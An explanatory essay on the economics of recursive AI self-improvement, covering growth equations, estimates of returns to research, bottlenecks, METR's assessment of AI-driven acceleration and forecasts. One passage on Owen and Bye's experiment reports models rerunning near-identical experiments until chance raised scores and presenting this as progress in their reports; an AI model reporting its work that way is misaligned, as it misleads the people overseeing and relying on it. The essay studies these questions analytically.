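Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

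$$g = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time *A* quadruples. Steady growth therefore needs a growing supply of researchers. If that supply grows at a constant rate, *A* eventually grows λ/β times as fast as the supply. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of research input.

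Now suppose AI does all the research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with each unit of computing power. Research labour is then *A* times the available computing power, *C*. If *C* stays fixed, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth keeps slowing down.

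Writers use the letter *r* for two different quantities. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use it for the ratio λ/β, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 at the threshold but can differ widely elsewhere. If λ is 1 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 4 and the exponent is 1.75.

### What a crossing would look like

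The table assumes that efficiency starts out doubling at a rate of once a year. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain.

| λ − β | Growth rate after ten doublings | Years for ten doublings | Years for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times the initial rate | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 2 times | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.07 times | 9.7 | 18.7 |
| 0 | Unchanged | 10 | 20 |
| −0.01 | 0.93 times | 10.4 | 21.5 |
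| −0.1 | Half | 14.4 | 43 |

The two rows closest to the threshold are hard to tell apart for a decade or more, but at 0.01 the equation gives infinite efficiency after 144 years, while at −0.01 growth slows forever. As with the multiplication factor in a nuclear pile, crossing the critical value changes the long-run outcome without causing a visible jump. Growth is abrupt only if λ exceeds β by a good margin. At 0.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency in under three years.

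The strength of the feedback, φ, could rise gradually, though nobody expects λ or β to. It is the percentage by which research labour grows when AI improves by 1%, and it is close to zero if AI hardly helps with research and 1 if AI does all of it. Growth accelerates once φ exceeds β/λ. With returns to research (λ/β) of 1.25, the threshold is φ = 0.8. If returns are below 1, growth doesn't accelerate even with full automation.

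If staff and computing power stayed fixed, the growth rate would fall until φ reached the threshold, level off there, and then start to rise. But AI companies keep adding people and chips, which could hide the dip, so accelerating progress alone doesn't show that the loop has passed its critical point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test called self-sustaining acceleration, which requires progress to keep speeding up even when outside inputs such as staff and computing power stop growing.

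### Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls the central unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further ability comes from using mental work to build better minds. He looks for evidence in computer chess, the evolution of human ancestors' brains, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. He also urges people on all sides to write down their return curves, so that they can check them against history and rule some out. The growth equation is one such curve, and its value for the returns to research has to be estimated from historical evidence.

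Moore's law suggests why returns might be high. Chips got much faster for decades even though the brains of the people designing them did not. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which the designers are AI systems running on the chips they design. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. In the growth equation, this model sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

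The equation counts only the amount of AI labour and not its quality, which matters to Yudkowsky. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this kind of equation, enough first-year computer science students could outdo any great AI researcher. Leaving out quality could bias the result in either direction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the equation as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But if AI can't do some essential part of research, extra copies will help much less than the equation implies.

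### Estimates from chess and other software

Erdil and colleagues show that the simplest way to estimate returns, dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research input, can be very misleading. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. They converted its Elo ratings into efficiency by treating a gain of about 99 points as equivalent to halving the computing power the program needs. They measured research input by the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform.

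Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the growth equation to the full history, allowing for random jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a neural network to judge positions. They found a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The two methods therefore put the same data on opposite sides of the threshold of 1, although the fitted estimate is not significantly different from 1. With the fitted values, ten doublings would cut the growth rate by 44%.

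For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over one or two decades, or less. They used the number of authors publishing on each subject as the input and started from deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β. The highest result, 3.5, is for SAT solvers, programs that solve logic problems. It depends on a rough inference that these algorithms improved about as fast as computer hardware.

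Every estimate depends on how research input is measured. The number of people working on the leading chess programs, for example, can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs of any kind. Using the faster-growing measure gives a lower estimate of returns. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues estimate returns of about 0.25, but the data are too weak to establish that the number of researchers had any effect.

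Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, summarises the software results as returns of about 1.25, with a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32. At those values, ten doublings raise the growth rate by 74%. With the same returns but a λ of 1, β would be 0.8 and the growth rate would quadruple. The returns determine whether a loop is above or below the threshold, but its acceleration also depends on how well research can be done in parallel.

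### Estimates for AI research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli reports that they put the returns between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says this estimate also accounts for kinds of AI progress other than efficiency, and puts the chance that software progress alone would accelerate at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

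Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated returns of 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and call for targeted experiments.

Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is the most recent. Most earlier studies measured the computing power needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much is needed to run one. Tadepalli therefore focuses on a study of open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for better hardware, the cost of running such models fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Dividing by the growth in research staff, which more than doubled each year, gives returns of about 1.4.

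Because that study covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training. One of these includes only improvements that help at any scale. By that measure, efficiency grows by less than 10% a year, which alone would put returns at about 0.1. The combined estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The 0.1 estimate weakens the case for an explosion on fixed computing power, because it suggests that most past gains in training efficiency depended on models getting bigger and might not continue if computing power stopped growing.

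In Tadepalli's simulations, returns were above 1 in 56% of cases. Progress accelerated in only 49%, because acceleration in the model also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

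Cunningham and colleagues put returns at about 1 because they estimate that both efficiency and research inputs, including computing power, triple each year. They list published estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put returns between 0.4 and 2.1.

They also calculate how strong the feedback must be for the loop to sustain itself. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those seven points must in turn roughly triple research effort, which takes an increase of about 15% per point. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the increase was recently about 9% per point, so seven points would not quite double research effort. On this rough estimate, the loop is at about 60% of its critical strength, and it has been getting stronger.

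The next table lists the estimates. Its last column shows how much faster or slower AI progress would be after ten doublings of efficiency if AI did all the research and λ were 0.5.

| Source | Kind of software | Returns to research | Range | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.5 times |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.3 times |
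| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 2.9 times |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 3.6 times |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 12 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.8 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 5.1 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.0 times |
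| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.3 times |

Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the loop would sustain itself. If returns are close to 1, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would change the pace of progress by about a factor of two, and the loop would take a long time to run away or die out.

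### Fast progress without crossing the threshold

A loop at or below its critical strength can still produce very fast progress. If AI makes software research ten times as fast when it takes over the work, and returns are exactly 1, progress will continue at ten times the old pace without accelerating further. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a tenfold speed-up means a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous whether or not progress keeps accelerating.

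Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If software has driven half of recent progress and computing power stops growing, software has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years' progress in one. An initial sixfold speed-up would be enough, even with returns of exactly 1.

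### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find, so sustained acceleration is unlikely. One of his main examples is Moore's law. According to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The growth equation already includes this effect, as β. The question is whether β is greater than λ, and the chip figures suggest it isn't. The 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings. Chip density doubled about twenty times over roughly the same four decades, which implies returns of around 5. Forethought gives a similar figure for computing power per dollar. With returns of 5 and a λ of 1, the doublings in Solomonoff's model would take 2 years, 1.15 years, 8 months and so on, adding up to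 4.7 years instead of 4. This estimate probably overstates the returns to thinking alone, since chip research also relied on growing spending on equipment and experiments.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware and software behind it. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in Elo. This partly reflects the choice of units, since the odds of winning still grow exponentially. Mathematically, switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't affect whether growth runs away, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

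The objection is stronger for real systems, which will hit limits long before infinity. Forethought very roughly estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits. If the recent relationship between computing power and ability holds, that would produce about four more jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. That is a lot of progress, but much less than a trillionfold gain suggests.

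### Why most feedback loops stay weak

AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common but very rarely become strong enough to dominate the world, so anyone who expects this one to be an exception needs a specific reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that a feedback loop doesn't by itself imply any particular kind of growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites an earlier loop, in which better chips run better chip-design tools.

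The best reply is that those loops had a low φ. If doubling the speed of chips makes chip designers only 7% more productive, φ is about 0.1, and the loop needs returns above 10 to sustain itself. Full automation would raise φ to 1 and lower the required returns to 1. This is a specific reason to expect AI to be different, but only to the extent that AI replaces researchers instead of helping them.

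Weak loops can also reinforce one another. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on work by Davidson, Halperin and others, describe a condition for this when several technologies feed into each other's research. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.7% and the rate of chip progress by 0.4%, and that a 1% improvement in chips raises the rate of chip progress by 0.7% and the rate of software progress by 0.4%. Neither technology could sustain its own growth alone, since 0.7 is less than the critical value of 1. But when both improve by 1% together, both rates rise by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. For this reason, Forethought raises its estimate of the chance of acceleration from 50% for software alone to 75% if AI also automates chip research, and 90% if it automates chip production too. The wider loops have longer delays, so they would start more slowly.

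### Why measurements near the threshold settle little

Even a precise measurement of today's returns would not be enough to forecast an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether growth runs away depends on how returns behave over the whole range of capability, and a measurement covers only part of that range. For example, if capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, its percentage growth rate keeps rising forever, but *A* never becomes infinite in a finite time. Capability would also stay finite if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, though the first few months could look like the start of a run to infinity.

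Returns can also fall after the loop has started. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that process may accelerate for a while, but even if it ends up needing no computing power, overall efficiency will only double.

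## Delays and bottlenecks in the research loop

The growth equation treats research as continuous, with every improvement immediately speeding up the next. A real laboratory has to write code, run experiments and train a model before it can use what it has learned. These delays limit the loop's speed even when it is above its critical level, and shortages of people or chips may slow it further.

### Growth in rounds

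Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026) compares AI research to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI research, the steps can last months or years.

If *A*ₙ is capability after *n* rounds and *f* is the gain from one round, then

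$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

Suppose capability starts at 1 and each monthly round adds the square of the current level. It rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first four months, and passes ten trillion after six. The continuous version of the same rule becomes infinite after one month. Growth in rounds stays finite but can still be extremely abrupt.

Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. Ord proves that this requires the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to infinity. The table, in which the first round takes a year, shows how small a difference in the lengths of later rounds can decide whether the total is finite.

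| Length of round *n* | Time for 1,000 rounds | Time for a million rounds | Time for infinitely many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*n* years | 7.5 years | 14.4 years | Never completed |
| 1/*n*^1.01 years | 7.3 years | 13.5 years | 101 years |
| Half the previous round | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

Larger gains per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. In the first row, capability stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it by 2^*A*. In the second row, capability becomes infinite even if round *n* adds only 1/*n*.

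Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model can take seconds, but such short loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they should soon run out of improvements. Forethought likewise finds the shortest delays in software and the longest in building chip factories.

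For this reason, Ord thinks the more likely kind of explosion is growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, and describes how it might unfold in four phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally capability levels off, perhaps far below the best possible mind, because of missing training data, the limits of neural networks or weaknesses in the AI that started the loop.

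Capability appears to head toward infinity only in the second phase, but its growth could be more dramatic in the third. If each round raises capability by half, three rounds a year multiply it by 3.4. A minimum generation time of ten days would allow 36 rounds a year, which would multiply capability by about two million unless it reached a ceiling first.

### The last human step

People are another source of delay. Suppose research consists of steps that must happen one after another, and AI makes a share *f* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, nearly instant. The speed-up is then

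$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

If the automated part of research takes almost no time, automating half the work doubles the speed of research, automating 90% speeds it up 10 times, and automating 99% speeds it up 100 times. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, automating 99% of the work speeds research up about 9 times.

The formula seems to predict a sudden takeoff. If the automated share of the work rises by ten percentage points a year, the first tenfold speed-up takes nine years, the second takes 11 months and the third takes about a month. When AI takes over the last human step, the pace jumps to the speed of the machines.

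Christiano replied to this argument in his 2018 essay. He argued that just before people leave a process altogether, they will be improving its results modestly, not holding everything up. AI will be able to do the last step badly before it can do it well, and a fast, mediocre substitute may be better than a slow expert.

For example, suppose machines run an experiment in a day and a person then spends a day choosing the next one. If AI can choose instantly but its choices are worth 40% as much, the laboratory should keep the person, because two experiments chosen by AI are worth less than the one the person would choose in the same two days. At 50% the two arrangements are equally productive, so the laboratory can switch to AI without a jump in progress. The rate of progress then gradually doubles as AI's choices become as good as the person's.

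This reply works less well for steps where a poor substitute is worthless, or where a rule requires a person. If a company required a person to approve every training run and then dropped the rule, it would remove a bottleneck all at once.

The share of research that AI has automated is hard to measure. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. But the speedup from automation depends on how much time the tasks take, not on their number. If AI automated all but five tasks, and those five used to take half the time, research would go at most twice as fast. A reader of an essay by Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same limit to programming. If half the work isn't coding, and neither half can substitute for the other, faster coding can at most double useful output.

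According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Computing power

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which research progress *R* depends on labour *L* and computing power *C*:

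$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. The table shows how much research speeds up when labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
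| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | No limit |

If σ is below 1, computing power sets a ceiling on progress, however many AI researchers there are. But the rows differ little at ten times the labour, so modest speed-ups are weak evidence of what a thousandfold increase in labour would do.

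In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from a decade of data on four AI companies. Using one version of their model, they found that labour and computing power can readily replace each other, which implies that there is no ceiling. When they accounted for how large experiments on leading models have become, they found that the two can't readily replace each other, which implies that a ceiling exists.

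People who expect a software explosion have two good replies to the pessimistic result. The first is that on a fixed stock of chips, the largest model a company can train no longer grows quickly, so the compute needed for experiments on leading models stops rising so much. More efficient software then reduces the compute each experiment needs. The second is that better researchers can learn more from each experiment, which is equivalent to having more chips. The first reply is weaker if many improvements show their value only in very large models, because experiments that use little compute would then miss them.

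Training time is a separate limit. Ord describes work by Eth and Davidson on AI that makes its own training faster, which shortens each generation. They don't expect generations to keep getting shorter indefinitely.

### How much AI has sped up research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on a real research loop. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's data on released and unreleased models, training, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

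Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

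These estimates imply a rough multiplication factor. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI speeds it up by a further 1.7 times or so. In the model of a nuclear pile below its critical level, a 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds to a multiplication factor of 0.4. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3, which would give a factor of 0.2 or 0.5. All three factors are below the critical value of 1, but the true factor could be higher because a loop needs several generations to show its full effect.

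AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than it speeds up progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates the speedup to researchers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if only algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in the measurements. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally (a σ of 1), research labour must have grown by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

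The result depends heavily on the assumed weights. If labour counted for a third of research instead of half, the same range would require 8 to 27 times the labour. METR's finding is also some evidence against the tightest bottleneck in the table. With a σ of 0.5, no amount of labour could have made algorithms improve more than twice as fast, unless the company also had much more computing power for experiments.

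In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited one new model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains.

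As ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep progress steady, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. AI could therefore be contributing a lot even when the trend is steady. The steady trend shows only that AI's contribution hasn't yet outpaced the growing difficulty.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

If chips are scarce, the ability to choose good experiments matters a great deal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability in 20 models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same second AI wrote the code in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt on each task.

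The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Being twice as efficient means reaching the same score with half the chip time. Among leading models, efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how long they took, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

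The choice of measure may explain part of this difference. Suppose experts score 1 after 40 hours, and each halving of their time lowers their score by 0.1. In efficiency, a model that scores 0.25 is 7.5 doublings behind the experts, one that scores 0.5 is 5 doublings behind, and one that scores 1 is level with them. If scores double at a steady rate, efficiency gains 2.5 doublings in the first period and 5 in the second. Efficiency gains would accelerate even though the trend in quality stayed the same.

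Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the models' work. They had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. They also found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have required invention. All eight tasks had quick, reliable scoring. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models tested fell by about half, although the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant.

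In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new way of training a model after its initial training. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous count, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, and their reports made this look like progress.

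Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training but still couldn't fully match its results, so coming up with an idea wasn't the only difficulty; carrying it out was hard too. This evidence comes from a single method, and Owen and Bye expect to repeat the test on others. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases a similar conclusion on two case studies and warns that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

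Together, these results suggest that AI can already get more research out of a laboratory's chips by choosing experiments well. If further progress depends on new methods, the loop could still slow down until models learn to invent them.

### Forecasts that depend on the loop

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the evidence similarly and cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

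The forecasting group AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

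Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into the AI Futures Project's earlier model. The chance that better choice of experiments alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that judgement improves as quickly in a leading laboratory as on their small tasks.

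Because most of these forecasts share one piece of evidence, their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Cotra and Mowshowitz both start from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

The forecasts also depend on whether the speed-up compounds, which is hard to tell from a year of data. Suppose AI research now runs at twice its old pace. In one scenario, it stays at that pace. In another, the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace. Both scenarios yield two years' worth of progress in the first twelve months, but ten years' worth takes five years in the first scenario and just under two in the second.

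### Recognising a self-sustaining loop

Cotra reports that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation of research as a plausible cause. Anthropic has said it may be about to meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the early warning threshold, though METR agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low. The acceleration threshold is useful as a warning, but a loop can double the pace of research and still be below its critical level.

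The share of code that AI writes doesn't show where the critical level is either, because the work AI doesn't do may limit progress. The test that Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration would give better evidence. If outside inputs were held fixed, each equal gain in capability would take less time than the one before if the loop were above its critical level, and more time if it were below.

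A company could try this by giving one research group a fixed allocation of chips and people for several generations of models. The group would have to avoid using methods developed elsewhere in the company. It would also need a measure of capability whose units mean the same thing throughout, because otherwise the changing pace could be an artefact of the scale.

Even this experiment could not show how the loop would end, because returns can change later. Ord therefore treats returns above 1 today as only limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 as only limited evidence against one. Ord also recommends tracking how returns change and how far generation times can fall, and suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times. Doubling times are not a substitute for generation times, because they can fall towards zero even when each round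 takes as long as the last, if each brings larger gains.

It could take a long time to tell whether a loop is above the critical level if it is close to that level. In a loop where λ exceeds β by 0.1, efficiency has to double ten times before the pace of progress doubles. If efficiency starts out tripling each year, that takes about four and a half years. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up already spans almost a factor of two, so measurements that imprecise could miss the change for most of that time. A loop far above the critical level would be detectable within a generation or two, but by then much of the time to respond might be gone.
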